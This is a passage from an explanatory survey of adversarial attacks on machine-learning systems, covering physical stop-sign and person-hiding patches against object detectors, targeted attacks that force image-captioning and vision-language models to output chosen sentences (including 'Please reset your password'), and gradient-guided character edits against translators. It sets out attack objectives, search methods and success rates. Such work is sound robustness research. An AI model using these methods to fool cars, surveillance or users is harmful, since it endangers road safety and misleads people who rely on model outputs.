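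In 2017, researchers began to disagree about whether altered stop signs could fool image-recognition systems. Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois first reported, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), that adversarial stop signs had little effect on a detector in outdoor video. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues then covered stop signs with posters that looked like faded signs, or put stickers on them, and got two road-sign classifiers to mislabel them from various distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested pretrained YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors on the pictures and videos of these signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper shows this in video frames but gives no detection rates, because Lu,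 Sibai and colleagues thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the input that classifiers and detectors receive. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign and scaled it to 32 × 32 pixels before classification, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector must place its own boxes and never does so exactly, so the pattern appears at different positions and sizes within the box. Each YOLO prediction also uses at least 64 × 64 pixels and draws on the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

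Their test was narrower than the title suggests, because Evtimov and colleagues had computed the signs against classifiers. It measured whether an attack on one kind of model carries over to another. Even between two Faster R-CNN detectors, DAG changes computed on the ZFNet version lowered the mAP of the VGG-16 version only from 69.14 to 66.01. An attack that uses the detector's own gradients might do much better.

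In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) tried to compute a single pattern that would hide stop signs from the detector Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each video, and used 12 of the videos to compute the pattern. For each frame they took the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave to any box, and they changed the pattern in steps of one brightness level to lower the average of these scores. A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single photograph, but a pattern that worked across the videos needed large, obvious changes. They printed three such patterns and stuck them on a real sign. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third was much more extreme and worked better, though they noted that the sign's poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

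### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a general method for making a pattern survive the camera. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, puts the changes of viewpoint and light into the attacker's objective. For an original x, an altered version x′ and a chosen class y, the attacker solves

maximise E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

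Here t is a random transformation, such as a 20-degree rotation combined with a smaller size and dimmer light, and E is the average over the transformations the attacker expects. The first term favours the chosen class. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the altered object looking like the original. The distance d between colours roughly matches human perception.

The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so at every step they estimate it from a batch of random transformations. They apply each transformation to the current pattern, run the results through the model, and average the gradients with respect to the pattern. A change that helps from the left and hurts from the right largely cancels out, leaving changes that help from most viewpoints. The method needs a gradient through each transformation as well as through the model. This is simple even for a solid object, because each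 pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner had attacked. They altered 1,000 images towards random target classes and applied 1,000 new random transformations to each. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of the transformed versions. They also had two objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong class in 31 and correctly in 10. Making an attack work across a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger and more visible change.

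### Stop signs made for detectors

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius et al., 2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN. Its loss averages the classification loss over all region proposals and over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations of a stop sign, and adds a penalty for distance from the normal sign. Non-maximum suppression either keeps or drops each box, and that choice has no useful gradient. At each step, the attack therefore runs the first stage, treats the surviving proposals as fixed, and computes the gradient through the second stage only. It changes only the red part of the sign so that people can still read the white lettering.

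Chen and colleagues printed two stop signs with patterns meant to make the detector report a "person" or a "sports ball", and a third meant to cause any wrong result. Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle. The detector reported the "person" sign as a person in 87% of the photographs, and failed to rank "stop sign" first in 93%. It reported the "sports ball" sign as a sports ball in only 40%. With a fainter pattern, it reported the "person" sign as a person in 13%. At an angle of 60 degrees, from which each sign was photographed once, the detector recognised all three signs with the stronger patterns as stop signs. Chen and colleagues had not simulated slanted views when they computed the patterns.

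They then drove towards the signs in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign beside each printed one as a control. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos, and this is what it reported for the printed signs:

| Printed sign | Frames | Stop sign | Chosen class | Nothing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 | 0 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
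| Any wrong result | 367 | 0 | – | 361 | 6 |

One of the 161 "sports ball" frames was also labelled "apple". In more than half the frames, the detector did not detect the signs meant to look like something else at all. Bad light or distance would have affected both the altered sign and the control, so these results are much stronger evidence than a video of an altered sign alone. However, each pattern was tested in only one drive.

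Eykholt and colleagues, from the team whose signs Lu's group had tested, replied with an attack on YOLO v2. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they varied the sign's position and rotation at random while computing the pattern. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because fine-grained patterns blurred at a distance. In videos that began 30 feet from the sign, YOLO missed a sign covered by their poster in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5%). With two rectangular stickers on a real sign, it missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. They also tried the reverse attack, on which they had spent much less time. YOLO detected stop signs where they had put stickers on a wall and a cupboard in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

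Lu's group had raised the question of whether a printed sign can fool a standard detector. These tests showed that it can if the attacker computes the sign against that detector. But Lu's group was right that the change has to be large. All the signs that worked reliably were visibly altered, and Chen and colleagues thought a person would probably notice.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small printed or pasted picture whose pixels may change by any amount, but whose area is limited. The first one, from Tom Brown and colleagues in 2017, made several ImageNet classifiers output "toaster" whenever it was in view. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *DPatch* that it had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which still detected the other objects in the picture. They trained a new patch using the detector's own loss, but with the patch labeled as the only object in the image. This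 rewarded a patch that drew all the region proposals to it, and a count confirmed that most of them ended up there.

The DPatch was a square of 20 or 40 pixels a side, usually in the top left corner of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, an untargeted patch lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 2.90. For YOLO, the paper reports a fall from 65.70 to zero, but its results for the 20 classes average about 3.4. The choice of target class mattered more than the patch's size or position. After the same amount of training, the mAP was 0.38 with a patch targeting "cow", 33.50 with one targeting "boat", and 0.29 with a "cow" patch of 16 times the area.

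Liu and colleagues tested their patch, DPatch, only by pasting it into image files, though they call it practical for the real world. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that they never clipped its pixels to valid colour values, so it couldn't be printed as computed. Their results are therefore evidence about how different parts of an image influence a detector's output, but they don't show whether the attack works in the street.

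Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch for printing. A person holds it in front of the body, about 40 cm square, and YOLO v2 should fail to see the person. People are a harder target than stop signs because they differ in shape, clothing and pose. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_nps adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and L_obj is the highest object probability in the image. At each step, the program pastes the patch onto the people in a batch of photographs, randomly resizing it, rotating it by up to 20 degrees, changing its brightness and contrast, and adding noise. It then uses the gradient to update the patch's pixels.

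They measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found, on the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs. They treated the detector's output on the original photographs as correct, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition. A patch of random noise, which also covers part of the body, lowered recall to 87.14%. The patch that minimised the object probability lowered it to 26.46%. A patch that minimised only the probability of the class "person" lowered it to 77.58%, and this approach tended to make the detector assign the person to another class instead of removing the box.

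These percentages come from patches pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They judged that it generally worked well if held in the right place, but gave no success rate for it.

### From the detector to the car

All the white-box results above come from convolutional detectors whose designs are about ten years old. Many newer detectors use transformers, and some of those don't use non-maximum suppression. An attacker who has their weights can still compute gradients of the box scores with respect to the pixels, but the old success rates can't be assumed to hold for these detectors.

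*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down with far less effort and expertise than an adversarial sticker takes. Signs also blow over or go missing without any attacker, so a self-driving car has to be safe when its detector finds no sign. This is a good argument against treating stickers as the main threat to road safety. It is weaker for false signs, because a car could obey one where no human driver would see a reason to.

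Tests on commercial systems have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs and no access to the system's internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; NDSS 2025) was the first large-scale measurement of existing academic attacks against commercial traffic-sign recognition. Some attacks reached 100% success against certain functions of certain systems, but these successes did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than the academic results suggested.

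The study gives one likely reason, a design common in commercial systems that it calls spatial memorization. The name suggests that the system remembers a sign after recognising it. If a single recognition is enough, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed in every frame. ShapeShifter's "person" sign would then have failed, because Faster R-CNN recognised it in one frame out of 405. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would follow the majority of frames, and by that rule their poster would have worked outdoors, where it succeeded in 72.5% of frames. Memory would help an attacker who wants the system to see a false sign, since one mistaken frame could be enough. The study proposes new measures of success that account for this memory.

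## How can a captioning model be made to say a chosen sentence?

An attack on a detector has to change many boxes, but each box has only a short list of possible classes. A captioning model instead outputs a sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, so the attacker cannot treat each caption as a class with its own logit. The scores for each word also depend on the words before it, so changing an early word affects the scores for every later word.

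Show-and-Tell, the system that captioned the altered stop sign as a teddy bear, uses the Inception v3 network as its encoder. Its decoder is a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the words so far. Backpropagation works through both parts, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how any pixel affects the logit of any word at any position. The attacker still needs a loss that is low when the model produces the chosen caption.

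### A loss for a whole sentence

Chen and colleagues called their attack Show-and-Fool. It follows the Carlini–Wagner attack, including the tanh formula and the search for the constant c that balances the loss against the size of the change. The new part is the loss. Let sₜ be the target caption's word at position t, and let zₜ(k) be the logit of word k at that position. The loss is

loss(x + δ) = Σₜ max( max{zₜ(k) : k ≠ sₜ} − zₜ(sₜ), −κ )

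Each term applies the Carlini–Wagner logit margin to one position in the caption, with words in place of classes. It is a hinge loss, which falls steadily and then goes flat once the target word's lead reaches the margin κ. Suppose the margin is 1 and the target caption has "teddy" in third place. If "teddy" has a logit of 4.0 and the best rival has 6.5, the term is 6.5 − 4.0 = 2.5, and the search will change pixels to raise "teddy" or lower the rival. Later "teddy" might have 7.2 and the best rival 6.0. The difference is then −1.2, which the formula cuts off at −1. The term's gradient is now zero, so the search turns to words that have not yet reached the margin. If a change made for another word reduces the lead of "teddy" below 1, its term affects the search again.

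The attack calculates the logits at each position by giving the decoder the target's own earlier words, regardless of what the current image would produce. The logits for "teddy" assume that the caption so far is "A brown", even if the decoder would still begin with "A red". This splits the problem of producing a sentence into a series of problems about single words. If every term is below zero, a decoder that always picks the top word will produce the target. It gets the first word right, so it computes the second from exactly the input that the attack assumed, and the same holds for each later word. Show-and-Tell ranks several candidate sentences, so low terms do not strictly guarantee the caption. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the system on the altered image and compared its caption with the target.

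They also tried the more obvious loss, the negative log-probability of the target sentence. It produced the exact caption for 95.4% of images, against 95.8% for the hinge loss, and needed slightly smaller changes to the images. They still recommended the hinge loss for testing other systems, because a defence that pushes probabilities close to 0 or 1 can make the softmax's gradients vanish.

### The test on 1,000 photographs

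Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random images from the validation set of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They took each image's target from the caption that Show-and-Tell produced for a different, randomly chosen photograph. They searched for c in five rounds, starting at 1, multiplying by ten until the attack succeeded, and then narrowing it down. For each value of c, they ran 1,000 steps of the optimiser Adam, which took about 38 seconds per image.

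The successful changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.21, on images with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image, each value would shift by about half a brightness level out of 255.

The remaining 4.2% of images did not produce the exact caption, but most of their captions were close to it. At c = 10, their BLEU score against the target was 0.73 for single words and 0.42 for runs of up to four. Giving the attack more freedom by raising c to 10,000 did not help much. The average change to the image grew from 3.4 to 23.3, but the single-word score stayed the same.

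Chen and colleagues deliberately used Show-and-Tell's own captions as targets, because a captioning model that has never seen a passive sentence in training may be unable to produce one for any image. The 95.8% success rate therefore shows that an attacker can give almost any photograph the caption of another, but not that an attacker can make the model output any English sentence.

### Keywords in any position

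An attacker may only need a caption to mention certain things. For keywords K₁ to K_M, Show-and-Fool uses a second loss:

Σⱼ minₜ max( max{zₜ(k) : k ≠ Kⱼ} − zₜ(Kⱼ), −κ )

The new element is the minimum over positions. If "dog" scores below the highest-scoring other word by 5 at the second position, by 1.5 at the fifth and by 6 at the ninth, its term is 1.5. The search works on the fifth position, where the gap is smallest, and ignores the others. The decoder has no target sentence to take as input, so the attack uses the model's current caption, starting with the one for the original photograph. Every five steps it runs the model again and replaces the input with the new caption, so the sentence changes gradually as the keywords appear.

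With two or more keywords, minimizing this loss can get stuck. Suppose the keywords are "dog" and "cat", and at the second position "dog" has a logit of 8.0, "cat" has 7.9, and no other word is close. The term for "dog" is −0.1 and the term for "cat" is 0.1. Both terms are low, but only one word can fill that position. Raising the logit for "dog" lowers its own term and raises the term for "cat" by the same amount, so the total does not improve.

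Chen and colleagues added a gate to keep keywords from competing for the same position in the caption. When one keyword has the highest logit at a position, the gate replaces the other keywords' loss terms there with a very large number, so their minimums have to come from other positions. With "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" as keywords, the attack turned "A cake that is sitting on a table" into "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

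For the keyword tests, they drew nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the caption of another random photograph and required all of them to appear:

| Goal | Success | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 |

Making the caption include two or three chosen keywords required larger changes to the image than making it match a whole chosen sentence, even though many more captions would have counted as a success. Chen and colleagues had noted that the keyword goal might be easier to meet but harder to optimise, because the attack also has to find a sensible sentence containing the keywords. When the three-keyword attack failed, the caption usually still contained one or two of the keywords.

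### Fooling the image classifier is not enough

A possibly simpler approach is to attack the encoder with the methods used on classifiers and let the decoder generate a caption from the encoder's incorrect output. Chen and colleagues tested this on 800 ImageNet photographs. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and the iterative sign method against Inception v3 with random target classes, and both reached the target class on every image. They then gave the altered images to Show-and-Tell.

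A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the target class's name or from up to five levels of broader terms, so "vegetable" or "food" would have passed for the class "broccoli". Even so, only 22.4% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 34.5% of the images from the iterative sign method succeeded. The changes to the images were also larger than those for one keyword, with average lengths of 2.87 and 15.6.

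A likely reason is that these attacks change the features only as far as the class label requires. The decoder uses those features differently, so a change that reverses the order of two class scores may hardly affect which words it picks. Chen and colleagues took the result as evidence that captioning is inherently harder to attack than classification, but it is better evidence that the attacker has to use the right loss. When the gradient also ran through the decoder, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with smaller changes.

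### Fixing some of the words

Show-and-Fool's keywords can appear anywhere in a caption. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead fixes words at particular positions and leaves the others open. For example, the target "a dog _ _ a beach" allows any two words in the blanks. The paper calls the open words latent, meaning that the attacker doesn't specify them but the calculation has to allow for them.

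The probability of a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that fit it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a caption with two blanks fits 100 million sentences, too many to sum over at every step. Xu, Wu and colleagues tried two ways to avoid computing the full sum.

The first is expectation–maximisation, a standard method for problems with unknown quantities. It alternates between two steps:

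1. With the image fixed, estimate how likely each word is in each blank. "Running on" might get most of the weight in the example, with some left for "sitting on".
2. With those estimates fixed, change the pixels to raise the average log-probability of the full sentences, minus a penalty λ‖δ‖₂² on the size of the change.

The attack keeps only the three most likely words for each blank, so two blanks give nine sentences instead of 100 million.

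The second method is a structural support vector machine, which extends the support vector machine from single labels to whole sequences. It first fills the blanks with the most likely words to complete the target sentence. It then looks for the highest-scoring rival sentence, where a rival's score is its log-probability plus 1 for each fixed position where it has a wrong word. Finally, the attack changes the pixels to raise the target's log-probability relative to the rival's. Unlike Show-and-Fool, which compares words separately at each position, this method compares whole sentences.

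Xu, Wu and colleagues attacked three captioning models with 1,000 MSCOCO images and five targets per image. From each complete target they made six partial ones, three with one to three blanks and three with only one to three fixed words. Two of the models, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, feed image features to the decoder at every word, while Show-and-Tell feeds them only at the start. The table gives the percentage of targets for which all the fixed words appeared in the right places, with EM for expectation–maximisation and SVM for the structural support vector machine:

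| Model and method | All words fixed | 1 blank | 2 blanks | 3 blanks | 1 fixed | 2 fixed | 3 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, EM | 99.3 | 91.5 | 75.9 | 56.0 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, SVM | 98.1 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| SCST, EM | 99.2 | 91.7 | 74.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 78.4 |
| SCST, SVM | 98.0 | 91.6 | 85.8 | 76.0 | 56.9 | 70.7 | 82.9 |
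| Show-and-Tell, EM | 44.0 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| Show-and-Tell, SVM | 49.2 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 39.8 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |

On the first two models, the attack failed more often when words were left open. Xu, Wu and colleagues explain that uncertainty about an open word affects the words after it. But the lower success rates come from the search, not from resistance in the models, because an image that produces a complete caption also satisfies every partial caption made from it. An attacker who filled the blanks with the original words and ran the complete attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell would have succeeded at least 99.3% of the time. The partial attack can, however, require a smaller change to the image. With one fixed word, expectation–maximisation needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.03 on Show-Attend-and-Tell, against 4.28 for complete captions.

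Show-and-Tell was much harder to attack, which Xu, Wu and colleagues attributed to its design. The image enters only at the first step, so the gradient for a late word has to pass back through all the earlier words to reach the pixels. As they expected, a fixed word was less likely to appear the later its position in the sentence.

Their figures for Show-and-Tell are well below the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues reported. They therefore also ran Show-and-Fool on the same trained copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had used. With the hinge loss, it produced the exact caption for 65.9% of targets. Expectation–maximisation reached 71.3%, with larger changes to the image. They used one fixed value of c, which sets the balance between success and the size of the change, whereas Chen and colleagues had searched for a suitable value for every image. This difference probably explains much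 of the gap.

A captioning attack's success rate means little without the size of the image change, because both depend heavily on how strongly the attack penalises that change. In a test on Show-Attend-and-Tell, expectation–maximisation succeeded 94.0% of the time for complete captions, with an average change of 1.69 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1). Making the penalty ten times heavier reduced the average change to 0.75 and the success rate to 41.3%. Increasing it tenfold again reduced them to 0.27 and 1.2%.

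In a small demonstration, Xu, Wu and colleagues also tried targets in a style that captioning models rarely produce. Of the three models, only Show-Attend-and-Tell could produce a passive sentence, and none could produce a sentence with a relative clause. This supports the caution of Chen and colleagues about the choice of targets, since the attacker controls the image but not what the decoder has learned to write.

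### Captions for regions and answers to questions

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked whether a system that first picks out parts of the image is harder to fool. Lu and colleagues had just reported that altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors, which suggested that finding regions might give some protection.

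One attack targets DenseCap, which proposes 1,000 regions in a photograph, ranks them, and writes a short caption for each. The attack keeps the regions where they are, pairs each with the same target caption, and changes the pixels to lower DenseCap's training loss as if these pairs were the right answers. In one example, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates on a table but captioned each one "a window on a building".

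With five target captions and 1,000 images, the attack failed on only 17 of the 5,000 combinations. With 1,000 target captions and five images, it succeeded on 97.24%. Both results use a loose test, which counts an attack as a success if any of the five top-ranked captions scores above 0.15 against the target on METEOR, a measure of sentence similarity. Results were lower on the stricter test that Chen and colleagues used, which requires the top-ranked caption to match the target exactly. For three of the five target captions, it did so on more than half the images, and for all five, more than 30% of the top-ranked captions matched on average. Finding regions first did not protect DenseCap from an attacker who could compute gradients through the whole system, at least when the altered image went straight into the model as a file.

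The same paper attacked two systems for visual question answering, which take an image and a question and choose an answer from a fixed list. The systems were MCB, which won a 2016 competition for this task, and N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question. The attacker could change the image but not the question, with a generous limit of 20 brightness levels on the root-mean-square change. With 6,000 pairs of question and target answer and five images, the attack produced the chosen answer 94% to 96% of the time on both systems.

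The attack usually failed when the target was the wrong type of answer for the question. In another test, with ten questions and 5,000 images, nine of the target answers worked on every image and the tenth worked on none. The question that failed was different for each system, and for N2NMN it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan". When Xu, Chen and colleagues deliberately paired questions with answers of the wrong type, such as a number for a question about colour, success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. When they tried to get "partly" as the answer to "What animal is next to the man?", the probability of MCB's top answer, "yes", was only 4.2%, but "partly" was not among the top five.

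They call this a language prior, a strong tendency to give answers that suit the question whatever the image shows. It limits this attack, whereas the attacks on classifiers could produce nearly every target label. But it gives the user little protection, because wrong answers that suit the question are the most believable. For example, an attacker who wants to mislead someone about the colour of a car will choose another colour, which suits the question.

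### Are current vision-language models as exposed?

The captioning models above had small decoders trained only on captions. A current vision-language model connects an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model trained on a very wide range of text, and users can ask it for a caption, an answer or a longer description. The same attack applies because the gradient of the sentence's log-probability can be backpropagated through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Researchers also use adversarial images to try to make models ignore their safety training, which is a different aim from causing a wrong description.

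Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, a 9-billion-parameter model with a CLIP encoder. They assumed an attacker who publishes altered images to mislead honest users, so they kept the changes very small, at most 1 or 4 brightness levels out of 255. They ran 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

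They measured the damage from untargeted attacks with CIDEr, a score that compares a caption with several human captions and gives rare words more weight. The lowest score is 0, and good captions can score above 100. On 1,000 MSCOCO images, OpenFlamingo's score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 with a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 with 4/255. Human captions shuffled among the wrong photographs scored about 3. With the 1/255 budget, OpenFlamingo described a photograph of horses grazing in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

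For the targeted attacks they chose two sentences and counted a success when the output contained the exact sentence:

| Target sentence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Please reset your password | 51.7% | 100% |
| A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination | 4.0% | 83.8% |

Neither sentence is a normal caption, and the first does not describe a picture. Chen and colleagues had to take their targets from captions that Show-and-Tell already produced. OpenFlamingo's language model can generate a far wider range of sentences, so the attacker has more targets to choose from.

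The number of steps matters as much as the budget. In a smaller test on 100 images with a budget of 1/255, the targeted attack succeeded on 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps in their main tests to limit computation, so their figures understate what an attacker could do with more steps. Lowering the quality of a caption took far fewer steps, and the CIDEr score fell by more than half after ten.

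A more recent test gave similar results on another model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied model that dates from 2023. They used 500 images per dataset and two untargeted attacks. The weaker one ran 100 steps of APGD against a single human caption. The stronger one used several human captions as the text to move away from, and attacked the images that survived again with more precise arithmetic. These were the CIDEr scores:

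| Photographs | Original | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k | 79.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

At the same budget of 8/255, the stronger attack removed most of the score that the weaker one had left. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made the model look slightly more robust than it is. The difference was larger for question answering. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3% with the weaker attack at 8/255 and to zero with the stronger one.

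Malik and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with 10,000 steps on 25 images, with three target captions each. The success rate was close to 100% at perturbation budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Schlarmann and Hein's for the larger budget. The outcome depends heavily on the image encoder. With an encoder trained on adversarial examples, the MSCOCO score under the stronger attack was 57.2 instead of 1.6.

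The success rate was much lower on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in 2025. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make it caption 200 MSCOCO photographs as "A coconut." They ran 500 steps of PGD against the image encoder alone, then 500 against the whole model. The budget was 16/255, four times the larger budget in the OpenFlamingo tests. The word "coconut" appeared in the model's output for only 38 images, or 19%. The attack worked on at least half of the photographs of trucks and of trains, but on none of those of birds or beds.

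Arokiaraj and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the attack and normal use. As in Show-and-Fool, the attack supplies the target's earlier words to the model when it computes the loss, so the loss for "coconut" assumes that the output already begins with "A". In normal use, the model chooses its own first word, and if that word is different, the rest of the sentence can follow the real content of the picture. Because of this known weakness, researchers have to check the caption the model generates on its own as well as the loss.

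The paper's more striking claim, that the image cannot influence the model's prediction after the word "A", needs caution. The paper bases this on its report that "coconut" always ranked exactly 3,488th among the model's 152,064 possible tokens at that step, for every photograph, with or without the attack. But a token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, so it contributes at least about 8.2 to the loss. The average over the target's three tokens would then be at least 2.7, which contradicts the paper's statement that the attack brought this loss close to zero. A rank that never changes across 200 different photographs may also mean that the measurement left the image out.

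The 38 successes are less open to doubt, but they come from one model, one target and one attack. They are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Malik and colleagues used ten times as many steps against the whole model as this attack used in total, so this attack's lower success rate is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-VL is more robust than LLaVA.

A single change can also work on many photographs. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a 2022 captioning model that divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The attack changes 7 of the 577 patches, about 1.2% of the image, and puts no limit on how much their pixels may change. It uses 20 photographs to compute one set of patches that lowers the loss for captions of the form "a picture of a balloon", then pastes those patches into new photographs. The patches are plainly visible, so the attack is closer to the adversarial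 patches for detectors than to the faint changes of Show-and-Fool.

In tests on sets of 50 new images, the chosen word appeared in 92% of captions for "balloon", 98% for "pillow" and 86% for "dough". With only three patches, the rates fell to 78%, 76% and 24%. The paper is a single-author preprint with a small test set. Its claim that none of the target words occur in BLIP's MSCOCO training captions is hard to believe, because one of those words, "bottle", is a labelled category in the dataset. Still, the attacker had to compute the patches only once for each word, as with the universal perturbations for classifiers.

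All these white-box tests used open-weight models released between 2022 and 2025. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested those two in *Beyond Random Starts* with images computed on other encoders. A low success rate in such a test could mean that the model is robust or only that the images did not transfer.

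## How can a gradient choose which word or letter to change in a translation?

The captioning attacks could change a pixel value slightly, such as from 100 to 101, but every edit to text replaces one whole letter or word with another. A translation system turns each letter or word into numbers, so the gradient still exists, but a small step along it usually leads to numbers that match no letter or word. Some attacks therefore use the gradient only to rank possible replacements. Others change the numbers freely and then choose the real word whose numbers are closest.

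### The flip score

Character-level translation systems commonly represent each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the actual letter is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. If J is the loss for the original translation, its estimated change is

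score(a → b) = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where x(a) and x(b) are the two entries at that position. Suppose the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter, 0.9 for one possible substitute and −0.1 for another. The first substitute scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the second −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. The attacker picks the first, which should raise the loss by about 0.7, while the second should lower it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues took this score from HotFlip, their earlier attack on text classifiers. It is fast to compute because one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for every single-character replacement. Testing each replacement separately in a sentence of 80 characters, with an alphabet of 60, would mean running the translator 80 × 59 = 4,720 times. The same derivatives can also be used to score insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters, because each of these amounts to several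 replacements. For example, inserting a letter moves every later letter in the word one place along.

The score is an estimate because it is calculated as if the slope stayed the same from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked it on a German test set by making the best-scoring replacement in every word of each sentence and comparing the predicted rise in the loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The score is a useful guide to which edits to try, but an attacker still has to run the translator to see what an edit does.

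### Choosing several edits

The number of combinations grows quickly. The 80-character sentence allows about 11 million pairs of replacements, so the attacker can't score every combination. Ebrahimi and colleagues used three kinds of search:

- A one-shot attack computes the gradient once and makes the best edit in every word at the same time. It is the fastest, but it ignores how one edit changes the effect of another.
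- A greedy attack makes the single best edit in the whole text, recomputes the gradient on the altered text, and repeats.
- Beam search keeps several partly edited versions of the text at each step, five in their tests. It ranks the possible next edits by the true loss so far plus the flip score of the new edit. An edit that looks second-best at first can then still win if it combines well with a later one.

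Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attacks on systems that translate TED talks into English. These systems read the source letter by letter and write the English word by word. A one-shot attack that made one edit in every word cut the BLEU score from 37.5 to 5.4 for French, from 31.8 to 5.5 for German and from 26.4 to 5.9 for Czech. Random edits did almost as much damage, so they argued that ruining a translation is a poor test of an attack on such a fragile system.

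### Removing or replacing one word

Some mistranslations are much worse than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had accidentally confused two Arabic words that differ by one character. To try to cause such a mistake on purpose, an attacker only has to change the loss.

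A controlled attack tries to remove one word from the translation. The attacker raises the loss for that word and ignores the rest of the sentence. Removing "not" or "joking" could reverse the meaning of a message, and removing a name could protect someone's privacy. With a greedy search, a successful removal took an average of 1.9 character edits for French and German and 1.5 for Czech. These averages include cases where the rest of the translation also got worse.

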